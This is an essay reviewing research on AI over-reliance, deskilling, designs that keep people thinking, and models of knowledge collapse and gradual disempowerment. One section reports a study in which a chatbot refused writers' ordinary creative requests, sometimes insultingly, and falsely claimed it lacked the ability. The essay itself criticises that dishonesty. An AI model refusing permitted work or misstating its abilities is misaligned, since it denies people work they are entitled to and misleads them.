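In medicine, a "cognitive forcing function" is an interruption at the moment of decision that pushes a doctor to reason instead of going with a first impression, such as a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI because explanations had not stopped people from following an AI's bad advice. People seemed to take the explanations as a sign that the system was competent, and didn't check them.

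In the experiment, 199 Americans looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

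| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a forcing function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Bad advice did a lot of damage, and the forcing functions undid slightly less than half of it. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so making people wait may work about as well as making them answer first.

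But the forcing functions didn't raise the overall score, so people must also have rejected more good advice. These averages imply that they chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once. At those rates, a forcing function improves results only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong one time in twenty, people would score about 4 percentage points lower with the forcing function. This is a rough calculation from small differences, but it suggests that as AI becomes more accurate, forcing functions will be worth having mainly if they preserve skill. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether they do, because they never gave people a later task without AI.

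The study reports a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. People did rate the forcing functions as more complex than the other designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but their trust in the AI and their wish to keep using it were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. The benefits may also be unequal. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing functions clearly helped people who enjoy hard thinking when the AI was wrong, while the others showed no significant gain. But both groups improved by a similar amount at spotting the ingredient to remove.

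More recent research often has the same gap. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several forcing functions for people who review AI-written plans and drafts. It looks at trust, overreliance and how critically people felt they had been thinking. None of these shows whether people could write a draft themselves.

### Hints instead of answers

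The best-known test that took the AI away is a randomised trial at a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand pupils, to three groups in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics in total. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems, then took an exam on very similar problems without laptops, books or notes.

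Only the practice period differed between the groups:

- The control group had their textbook and notes.
- A second group also had "GPT Base", a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers told it to act as a tutor, but it gave full answers when pupils asked for them.
- A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with more instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solutions and the mistakes that pupils often make, and the researchers told the chatbot to give hints without giving away the answer.

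The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average marks and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Together they imply these scores:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam, a loss of 5.4 marks out of 100, with a likely range of about 1 to 10. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam, with a likely range from a loss of about 3 marks to a gain of about 2. The hints therefore prevented most or all of the harm, but pupils who had them learned no more than pupils with a textbook, despite much higher practice scores.

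Pupils with GPT Base most often just asked "What is the answer?", and GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. They may have done worse in the exam because wrong answers misled them, or because copying replaced practice. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation, because there was little sign that pupils did much worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong.

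Their analysis doesn't settle whether copying caused the loss. For problems on which GPT Base made no errors, the estimated loss was 3.5 marks and could be due to chance. GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to withhold them, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. But the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues support the copying explanation, because people who asked for answers did worse afterwards even though the answers were correct.

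Pupils couldn't tell which tool was better for them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. Pupils had a reason to copy answers, because marks from the practice period counted towards their grades. Those who practised only to prepare for the exam might have asked for fewer answers.

The trial covered one subject in one school, and the exam came straight after the practice. Alp Sungu, who worked on the trial, says in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they tested a single tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering", so a better tutor might produce a real gain. There is some evidence that hints can produce one. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment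 with 274 people that compared hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors and no help. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given no help, though the difference between the two kinds of hint wasn't significant.

### Showing people how they use AI

Unlike GPT Tutor, which worked by taking away a choice, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tried to change what people choose. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised on ten fraction problems and then had to solve six more alone. Four of the five groups had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request.

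After each problem, some people got short written feedback on how they had used the AI assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next time. The feedback included no instruction to use the assistant less. Others earned points according to how much they did themselves: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

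| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The people who got feedback, with or without the points, averaged about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for the AI users who got none. The points had no detectable effect on either measure, but they weren't worth any money, so we can't infer much about what a real reward would do.

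The feedback brought people back to about the level of those who had never had AI, but not clearly above it. It is also unclear why the feedback worked. On average, people who received it asked for only about half an answer fewer across the nine problems that counted, yet they solved a third of a problem more on a six-problem test. The drop in requests seems too small to explain the whole gain, so the feedback may also have made people pay more attention or reminded them that a test was coming.

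Even so, this is the most encouraging of these results for adults, because participants could still get a full answer and Maier and colleagues measured what participants could do without it. The extra thinking didn't feel harder. People with feedback rated their effort during practice at 7.24 out of 9, compared with 7.55 for people who had the AI alone. We don't know whether people would still read the feedback after a month of seeing it every day.

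### Koralus's Socratic AI

Unlike fraction problems, which have right answers, the decision about the woman's mother depends partly on values. For such decisions, Koralus proposes an AI that would question people about their beliefs, as Socrates did, instead of telling them what to believe. He offers this as a way out of his dilemma between losing agency without AI and losing autonomy with it.

He illustrates this with a standard puzzle. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is a true belief with a good justification, and that looking at a watch justifies a belief about the time. A philosopher then asks whether a person knows the time if they look at a stopped watch that happens to show noon when it is noon. Most people say no, and many then change their view of knowledge. The question came from someone else, but they answered it by their own standards, so the new view is still theirs.

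Koralus argues that people should aim for judgments they would keep whichever of the relevant questions they considered. He calls this "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. An AI would help by drawing on the questions that communities of inquirers have come to regard as important for each subject. A good philosophy tutor already does this, making sure that students face the main questions without requiring them to reach the tutor's conclusion. Users would own and control their AI, their conversations would stay private, and they could choose among competing systems.

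A questioner also frames the choice. Koralus acknowledges that a tutor's own view guides which questions come up, and that a manipulator can look much like a philosopher. If the chatbot asks the woman, "Could you forgive yourself if she died waiting for surgery?", she may start to favour the operation. If it asks, "Would she want to spend three months of this year in hospital?", she may turn against the operation. Both questions are fair, and neither contains a false statement.

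Koralus answers that the AI must itself be seeking the truth. But the woman can't see an AI's aims any more than a stranger's. She has some protection, because she can read the questions and consider which ones someone on the other side would raise. That is harder with a ranked list of options, where she may never learn what the system left out.

Questioning also takes time and has no natural end. Koralus accepts that unlimited questioning leads to scepticism and paralysis, so the AI needs a rule for when the user has considered enough. Whoever sets that rule also has some influence over the user's conclusion.

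Another problem is that people can choose their community. Someone who dislikes awkward questions could pick one where nobody asks them, and a competitive market would supply an AI to match. Competition might then make these systems better at flattering their users, although Koralus wants it to make them better at seeking truth.

### A test of AI that asks questions

Koralus didn't test his proposal. The closest test is a school experiment by Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*. In three groups of 90, 270 pupils considered how a community should respond to worsening climate impacts. One group investigated the problem with an AI that asked questions, pressed them for evidence and reasons, and raised the interests of people they had forgotten, but would not make the decision. A second group did the same investigation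 with printed questions and a teacher's help. The third had ordinary lessons on the same material.

Each pupil filled in worksheets alone before and after the lessons, without the AI, which was available only during the lessons. Markers scored seven steps of the decision, such as comparing the options and planning how to monitor the results, for a total between 7 and 28.

| Group | Before | After |
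| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation with AI | 12.3 | 18.3 |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 |

Pupils who investigated without AI gained about 2.0 points more than pupils in ordinary lessons, and those who investigated with AI gained another 1.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving pupils a decision to work through, which a school can do on paper. The AI helped most with the later steps, perhaps because it could respond to what each pupil had written.

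Gousopoulos assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so a few good teachers or lively classes could account for some of the difference. The final worksheets came soon after the lessons, so they can't show whether the gain lasted. None of the 1,890 ratings dropped from the first test to the second, which is surprising because scores for written work usually vary a little by chance. Another school should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

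Pupils who more often checked the AI's claims against their sources improved more (r = 0.52). Checking may have helped them learn, but keen pupils probably both check more and learn more. The AI asked for reasons, raised objections and posed questions together, so the experiment can't show how well each method works by itself.

### Objections and withheld conclusions

Some proposals go further than having AI ask questions. *Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)* (Deliu, 2025) proposes that AI give the strongest case for two opposing views, withhold any conclusion, and then ask the user which argument most challenges their beliefs and what evidence would change their mind. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing people several AI systems that openly disagree, so that the user has to judge between them. Neither paper tests its proposal.

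An AI that always presents two equally strong cases will mislead people whenever the evidence favours one side. If studies clearly show that patients like her mother live longer with surgery, the woman needs to know that, even if she then decides against it for other reasons. It would be better for the AI to state the facts plainly and argue about the decision. Deliu also recognises that some people may become unable to decide. She would have the AI adjust how much it contradicts each user to what that person can tolerate, which it would have to keep judging.

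### AI that refuses to do the work

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) studied the strictest method, which is for the AI to refuse to help. They asked 22 creative writers to bring ordinary requests, such as for a story outline, to a chatbot, which refused them. The refusals explained what AI lacks and what the writer would miss by using it, and suggested three other things to do. Some began by asking why the writer wanted help. The tone ranged from polite to insulting.

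Some writers changed their plans when the AI refused. One had planned to edit whatever the AI produced, but decided to look for real experiences to draw on first. Others wanted to ignore the refusal or use a different AI. Writers differed on when a refusal would help. One feared that people would "give up easier" if it came at the start, while another said that a refusal once the ideas were clear "will affect my enjoyment". Many accepted refusals for creative work but expected the AI to look up facts and correct grammar.

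Writers with a fixed aim found that being asked for a reason helped them see why they were turning to AI, but one who wrote more freely said there might be no motivation to put into words.

Qin and colleagues interviewed writers about their reactions but didn't measure whether anyone wrote better alone afterwards. The refusals also had an honesty problem, because writers had just watched the chatbot fulfil the same requests when it told them that, as an AI, it lacked what the task needed. If a chatbot declines in order to help someone practise, it should say that it could do the work and explain why it won't.

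### What people give up

All these methods give up some of what makes AI useful. If the woman forms her own view first, answers five questions and writes the draft herself, the difficult letter might take her two hours instead of three. She loses most of the time the chatbot could have saved by writing it for her. Better design can't recover all of that time, because she practises by doing the weighing and wording herself. It can save her time on the parts she doesn't need to practise, such as finding studies of the operation or looking up medical terms.

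The methods also work only while people stick to them. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and another staff member attended every session to make sure pupils didn't open other programs or websites. At home, a pupil who gets a hint from GPT Tutor can paste the same problem into an ordinary chatbot. Maier and colleagues cite research in which users got round such limits when an unrestricted AI was available. They also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, so the pupils who most need practice may be the first to stop using these methods.

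An adult who chooses a method for herself has less reason to evade it, but she can drop it whenever she is tired. These methods will therefore probably work best where someone supervises, as in a classroom, or where the user wants the skill for its own sake.

### What companies promise

ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode all emphasise guiding questions and the learner's own reasoning. They resemble GPT Tutor, so they plausibly prevent some of the harm that GPT Base caused. But a student has to choose them over the ordinary chatbot, and the Turkish pupils couldn't tell which kind of tool was lowering their marks.

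Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, acknowledges that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT can harm critical thinking when students use them without teaching safeguards. Microsoft sells AI, so this admission is partly against its own interest, but it also gives schools a reason to buy products with built-in safeguards.

Ordinary chatbots are a harder case because a company that makes its chatbot slower or more demanding may lose users to a rival. Xu and colleagues blame a belief among designers that less "friction", or effort for the user, is always better. Their main evidence is that 67.3% of a set of research papers from early 2026 favoured ease of use. But a computer program sorted those papers, and they reflect what researchers study rather than what companies build. Anthropic's finding that users tend to approve of conversations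 in which they risk handing over their judgment is a better reason for concern.

The incentive is weaker when the customer isn't the user. A school wants its pupils to pass exams without AI, and a hospital may want doctors who can work when the system is down. Either could ask a supplier for evidence of how people perform after the AI is taken away, which the Turkish trial measured. Without such results, a buyer can't tell whether a learning mode works or only asks more questions.

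OpenAI's most recent general promise is in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, now lists human agency as one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and the models should treat a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values.

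This probably means that if the woman asks for a finished letter, ChatGPT should write it. That is a reasonable policy for adults, because a chatbot that refused in order to make her practice would be overriding her choice while claiming to protect her self-government. The value could matter more when her request is ambiguous. "Help me with this letter" might mean that she wants a draft or that she wants someone to question her reasoning, and a chatbot could ask which.

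A person can also decide in advance what not to use AI for. She might tell a chatbot in January never to write letters to her family, then ask it for one in June when she is tired and upset. Both instructions are hers, and she gave the first because she expected moments like this. A chatbot that simply follows her latest request won't help her keep her rule, but one that refuses may be unbearable when she has good reason to break it. It could remind her of the rule, ask whether she still wants the letter, and write it if she says yes.

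## Can a society hold back, and can it turn back later?

A society can limit its reliance on AI, but this is harder than for one person, because much of the harm from each person's reliance falls on others. It can probably turn back later, if the people who give up AI go without it long enough to relearn their skills. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models that nobody has fitted to real data, so the mechanisms they describe deserve more trust than the numbers they produce.

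### How sensible choices add up badly

Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon tracing a rare fault in her code, then takes half an hour to explain the solution on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. If the explanation saves 1,000 other people a minute each, it saves them nearly 17 hours in total but brings her almost no benefit. If a chatbot finds the fault in a minute instead, she is right to use it, but nobody else learns from the solution.

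There are signs that people now share less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. Some of the missing questions may also have been already answered on the site. The drop shows that people shared less in one place, but it doesn't prove that they know less.

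Copying causes a related problem, known as Rogers' paradox. Copying what someone else has found out takes less effort than finding it out oneself, so copiers do well while they are rare. As they multiply, fewer people check whether the copied knowledge is still true. In the end copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the population gains nothing from copying. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy an AI that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained unless people could relearn for themselves after a copied answer failed. That helps only if people are still able to relearn, and reliance on AI can erode that ability.

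AI can also get worse when it learns from its own output, because the rarer parts of human writing disappear. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) concludes that, without intervention, AI use will "assuredly" reduce welfare in this way, even when it is sensible for each person. That conclusion is too strong, because AI-written text is already common on Wikipedia and in the news, yet chatbots have kept improving.

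Competition adds to the pressure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight will lose to companies that hand more decisions to AI, and that states face the same pressure from their rivals. People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. A student who expects AI to do a job well by the time she graduates has little reason to train for it, and employers have little reason to train her. If enough people think this way, the job will go to AI because no one will have learned to do it.

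### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues worry most about what happens after AI has taken over much of this work. They argue that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without human work. Workers can strike, taxpayers fund the state, and soldiers can refuse orders. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used automated police would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to involve them less in politics.

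If the state no longer needed people's taxes or work, they would have less self-government even if they all stayed mentally sharp. The woman whose mother may have a heart operation might write an excellent letter to her representative about hospital funding without any help, but it would achieve little.

Some remedies could make the problem worse. If people lose their wages and live on state support, they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Rules that require human oversight give up some of AI's benefits, so stricter rules give companies more to gain from evasion. A country that holds back alone may also fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

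Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. People might organise, change laws or refuse to use AI, and the expectation of very powerful AI could set off conflict before anyone builds it. This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as the likely outcome. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop it. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence politics and culture, and that states could use AI to head off protest. This explains how resistance could fail, but gives little idea how likely that is. The argument also requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role, which doesn't exist yet.

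### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give the most precise account of how private choices could damage shared knowledge. Their model works like this:

1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how heart operations usually turn out, and personal knowledge, such as one patient's medical history. Personal knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.
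2. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear.
3. When people work hard on their own case, they also add a little to general knowledge, which everyone in their community can use.
4. People choose how hard to work by looking only at the benefit to their own case.
5. AI gives advice about the personal case. The better the advice, the less people gain by working on it themselves, so they make less effort.
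6. General knowledge then shrinks, which makes personal effort even less useful.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the facts. The next group of people inherits

X′ = 1 / [d + 1 / (X + nE)],

where E is each person's effort, n is the number of people who pool what they learn, and d is how fast the world changes.

The stock can collapse to zero if people cut their effort sharply enough when the reward for learning falls. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward makes people learn about a third less. If they react more strongly than that, there is a tipping point above which the stock can sustain itself and below which it shrinks to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy even the largest stock collapses.

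People who react less strongly avoid the tipping point, but they can still end up worse off. The table shows this for an elasticity of 1, using illustrative values (n = 10, d = 0.25) that nobody has measured. People start with a precision of 0.5 about their own case, and each unit of effort adds 1 to the precision of both kinds of knowledge. A decision is worth 1 if the person gets both the general facts and their own case right, and 0 otherwise.

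| Precision of AI advice | Learning effort, compared with no AI | General facts right | Own case right | Value of decisions, minus effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 86% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 42% | 80% | 80% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 19% | 73% | 89% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 9% | 65% | 94% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 2% | 49% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 21% | Almost 100% | 0.21 |

People are best off when AI is fairly accurate and worst off when it is extremely accurate. Each group of users is still right to take the AI's advice, because refusing it would not restore the general knowledge that has been lost and would leave them with less information about their own case.

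The last row also shows a weakness in the model. In that row, AI has complete information about the mother's case, while people know very little about how heart operations work. In reality, a system that could advise her so well would need a great deal of information about operations, and could explain it to people. Acemoglu and colleagues leave this out by assuming that people already share general knowledge well without AI. In an extension where better AI also helps people pool knowledge, they are still best off with AI of limited accuracy, but only if the pooling doesn't improve too quickly.

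### A moratorium, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues work out a two-phase policy for the case with a tipping point. A regulator first suppresses all personal advice from AI, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows the advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that makes people best off, by adding random errors to anything more accurate. If general knowledge is still plentiful, the cap alone is enough.

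The moratorium has to start before general knowledge falls below the tipping point that would exist with no AI at all, because after that even a complete ban can't bring it back. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a policy by average welfare over an unlimited future, so the welfare lost during a moratorium doesn't affect its score. A moratorium of thirty years would score as well as one of thirty days, although people would go without useful advice for a generation.

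The cap leaves little room for error, because when very many people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes complete collapse. A regulator who wanted the most benefit would have to set the cap fairly close to that level without any reliable way to measure it.

The cap would also mean deliberately giving people worse advice than they could have had. If it applied to cancer screening, radiologists would miss tumours that the uncapped program would have found, and the women with those tumours would suffer so that knowledge could be preserved for later patients.

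Lower accuracy may not be the best way to keep people learning. In the Turkish school trial, the chatbot that did less harm had the correct solutions but withheld them. This suggests that a regulator could preserve learning by changing when and how people get answers, without making the answers less accurate. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, also mentions that other ways of reducing reliance on AI recommendations may work.

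### Who else keeps knowledge alive?

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same. Each group makes one choice about learning and then gives way to the next, so no older people pass on what they know. Robbins cites the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that roughly a third of adult women in every human population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. Much of these women's work goes into helping younger people. Better AI advice likewise gives an experienced surgeon no reason to stop training juniors, because she doesn't train them to solve a case of her own.

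If even a few people like this keep adding to general knowledge, it can't fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same result in an extension of their model where AI makes its own discoveries. But in that extension, more accurate advice still lowers the level at which general knowledge settles. Robbins's objection therefore rules out total collapse but not a serious decline.

The floor may not last either. Today's older experts gained their knowledge by doing the work for decades. If junior doctors let AI do it, there will be fewer such experts in forty years, however willing those experts are to teach. Robbins wants institutions to create senior posts for people who audit AI's output and use its mistakes to improve standards. These posts would use existing experts well but would also need a supply of new ones.

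Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and to similar AI systems in mathematics and weather prediction. AI can also help people share more of what they know, such as by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. In their extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues treat AI's discoveries as a fixed amount while its advice improves, but the same progress is likely to improve both. General knowledge might then grow even as people learn less. That would keep decisions from getting worse, but people would depend on AI for general knowledge as well as advice.

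They also stress that nobody has measured how much people cut back on learning when AI improves. The reaction probably differs between fields. A doctor has to pass exams and can be sued, so she may keep studying when a hobby programmer would stop.

In the model, better sharing of human knowledge helps no matter how accurate AI is. In the example above, if 100 people instead of 10 pooled what they learned, the value of decisions at an AI precision of 5 would rise from 0.48 to 0.76, which is higher than any cap could achieve with 10 people. Kallel and El Louadi recommend open repositories, professional bodies and universities that check and publish what people find out. A country can pay for these without persuading other countries to join, and no company has to make its product worse.

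### Enforcing a cap when people can download the models

A cap on accuracy would be hard to enforce because anyone can download open-weight models and run them without going through the company that made them. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

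By any of these estimates, a cap at the level of today's best chatbots would stop working as a hard limit within about a year, because people could download a better model. A stricter cap would fail sooner, and one below the level of existing open models would fail at once, since nobody can recall copies people already have. A government could ban such models, but people could still use a service in another country.

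A cap that some people evade could still have some effect, because the largest models need expensive hardware and most people use whatever is easiest. Shared knowledge depends on how much people learn on average, so a rule that changed the default for most users might help even if a determined minority avoided it. But people in competitive jobs would gain most from avoiding it, and their rivals would then have a reason to do the same.

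Kallel and El Louadi think limits are more practical within one profession than worldwide, because several professions already restrict how members may give advice. A medical regulator can't stop a surgeon from downloading an AI model, but it can require her to pass an exam without using one.

### When a dependent population goes back

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, asks what happens if people who have lost their skills want to return to unaided work. Lambiotte models a population whose members copy each other, whereas Caosun and Aral modeled one worker's output and skill.

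Everyone in the model does the same kind of task, with or without AI. Unaided work pays s, the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Work with AI pays b, whoever does it. Skill rises towards 1 while people work unaided and falls towards 0 while they use AI. From time to time, each person looks at someone else chosen at random. If that person works the other way, they copy them with probability

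0.5 + 0.4 × (the other person's pay − their own pay).

If everyone starts as an expert, unaided work has a payoff of 1. A few people who try AI will attract others only if their payoff is higher, so AI use spreads when b is above 1.

Returning to unaided work is harder because people who have relied on AI for a long time have almost no skill. Someone who gives up AI earns close to nothing at first and improves with practice, but may go back to AI before others see any reason to follow. Unaided work spreads only if each person who returns to it wins over, on average, more than one AI user before going back to AI. This happens only if their average skill while they work unaided is higher than b.

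The outcome depends on the ratio of two times: how long a person who gives up AI typically goes without it, divided by how long skills take to adjust. Suppose people reconsider how they work about once a week, so that someone who gives up AI lasts about two weeks without it. If regaining 63% of a skill takes five weeks, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. If it takes two and a half weeks, the ratio is 0.8.

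| Ratio | AI spreads among experts when b is above | A dependent population returns when b is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.49 |

Between these thresholds, a population can remain either independent of AI or dependent on it. At b = 0.6, experts have no reason to adopt AI, but a population that already depends on it stays dependent, even though everyone would produce more with their old skills.

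The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the threshold for return. Once people have lost the skill completely, they start again from nothing, whether losing it took a month or ten years. Return then depends on how quickly they relearn. Lambiotte checked this by simulating 20 unskilled people who gave up AI among 10,000 who still used it. Their chance of bringing most of the others back fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34, and this didn't change when people forgot four times as fast.

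Forgetting matters earlier, while people still have skills to lose. At b = 0.6, if people forget slowly, a population whose skills have adjusted to its habits tips into dependence once about 71% of people use AI. If people forget four times as fast, the population tips at 48%.

Whether a society can turn back also depends on who has the skills. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70% of people used AI and the average skill was 0.6. Populations went back to unaided work if non-users had most of the skill, but ended with everyone using AI if AI users had most of it. Skill held by a non-user had about three times as much influence as skill held by an AI user, whose skill was constantly fading. This is a good reason for a society to keep some people who regularly work without AI, even if most people use it.

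### What a temporary price cut can do

A price cut raises b because it makes AI-assisted work more profitable. To study this, Lambiotte added a 2% chance that people pick a way of working at random when they reconsider, because a population made up only of experts would otherwise have nobody to copy AI use from. This narrows the range of b in which both outcomes are stable to about 0.48–0.82.

Suppose b is 0.6 and nearly everyone works unaided. A company then cuts its prices, which raises b to 1.2, and later restores them. If people reconsider once a week and skills adjust over five weeks, the simulations give these results:

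| Length of the price cut | Populations that still relied on AI long afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 15 weeks | None |
| 16 weeks | 30% |
| 17 weeks or more | All |

About four months of cheap AI would be enough to lock people into depending on it. Before the price cut, they earned nearly 1 working unaided. Afterwards, most earn 0.6 with AI and have lost the skill they would need to do better.

If people forget more slowly, the price cut has to last longer. It has to last about 37 weeks if skills fade over twenty weeks instead of five. AI that keeps people thinking could give a society more time to notice the problem, but it wouldn't make returning easier once the skills had gone. That would take training or another way to help people relearn faster.

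A rule that keeps people off AI for longer should help in the same way as faster relearning, because both raise the ratio of the time people last without AI to the time their skills take to adjust. If that ratio were typically four, the return threshold would be at least 0.8. A school or firm that tries unaided work for a year therefore has a better chance than one that tries it for a week. Heavy users in South Korea went without chatbots for four days, which was probably too short to show whether they could have regained their skills.

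### The assumptions behind the lock-in

People in Lambiotte's model stay trapped only because they don't look ahead. Suppose a worker has no skill left, could earn 0.6 with AI, and has skills that adjust over five weeks. If she works unaided, she will be earning more than she would with AI within five weeks, and will have made up all her lost earnings after about eleven. She doesn't need anyone else to join her. A person who understood this and could afford about a month of lower earnings would go back to working unaided.

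Lambiotte's trap therefore differs from knowledge collapse, where each person may be acting sensibly and only a collective decision can help. Information, savings or a patient employer might be enough to get people out of Lambiotte's trap. But if relearning took five years instead of five weeks, the same person would need about eleven years to break even, and many people would reasonably stay with AI.

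The result also depends on everyone benefiting equally from AI, whatever their skill. In practice, an experienced programmer may get more out of AI than a beginner, in which case losing skill would make AI-assisted work worse too. Lambiotte tested this in a version of the model where AI-assisted work also lost value as more people used AI. The range of b in which both outcomes were stable was 0.24 wide when skill didn't affect the value of AI-assisted work. It shrank to 0.05 when full skill added 0.4 to that value.

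AI-assisted work can lose value in this way because people who use the same tools produce similar results. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes this loss of originality in a closely related model. In a simplified version of the model, adoption jumps when AI's benefit rises to about 0.925 and falls back only when the benefit drops to about 0.325. The paper also finds that more varied AI output can make widespread adoption harder to reverse, because AI-assisted work then stays valuable when everyone uses AI. But more varied AI would also reduce the danger of millions of people sharing the same errors.

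We can learn little from either model about a future in which b stays well above 1. If AI does a task better than any expert could, people who keep using it aren't trapped in worse work. They may still want to keep the skill as a fallback or for its own sake, but neither model includes these reasons.

Researchers could test the main assumptions:

| Result | Assumptions behind it | Data that would test it |
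| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge can collapse | People cut their learning sharply when AI improves, and AI adds little knowledge of its own | What people share before and after AI reaches different firms, including what they share privately |
| More accurate AI can make people worse off | Personal advice is useless without general knowledge | Whether decisions get worse in fields where people have long relied on accurate AI |
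| A population stays dependent when unaided work would pay more | People copy others and don't look ahead | Whether people go back to unaided work after AI becomes more expensive |
| The gap between adopting and returning is wide | AI pays the same whatever the user's skill | How much better skilled people do with AI than unskilled people |
| Relearning sets the return threshold and forgetting doesn't | Long-term users have lost nearly all their skill | Repeated tests of the same people before, during and after AI use |

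The most useful experiment would be to pay randomly chosen heavy users to work without AI for two weeks, two months or six months. Researchers could test their skills every week, then stop the payments and see who kept working without AI. If people returned to AI even after their unaided work had become better, that would be evidence that they don't look ahead. If colleagues of the participants also began working without AI, that would be evidence that unaided work can spread. Outages and bans could provide rougher evidence at lower cost, if someone had measured people's unaided performance beforehand.

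## What have schools, professions and governments restricted, and did it work?

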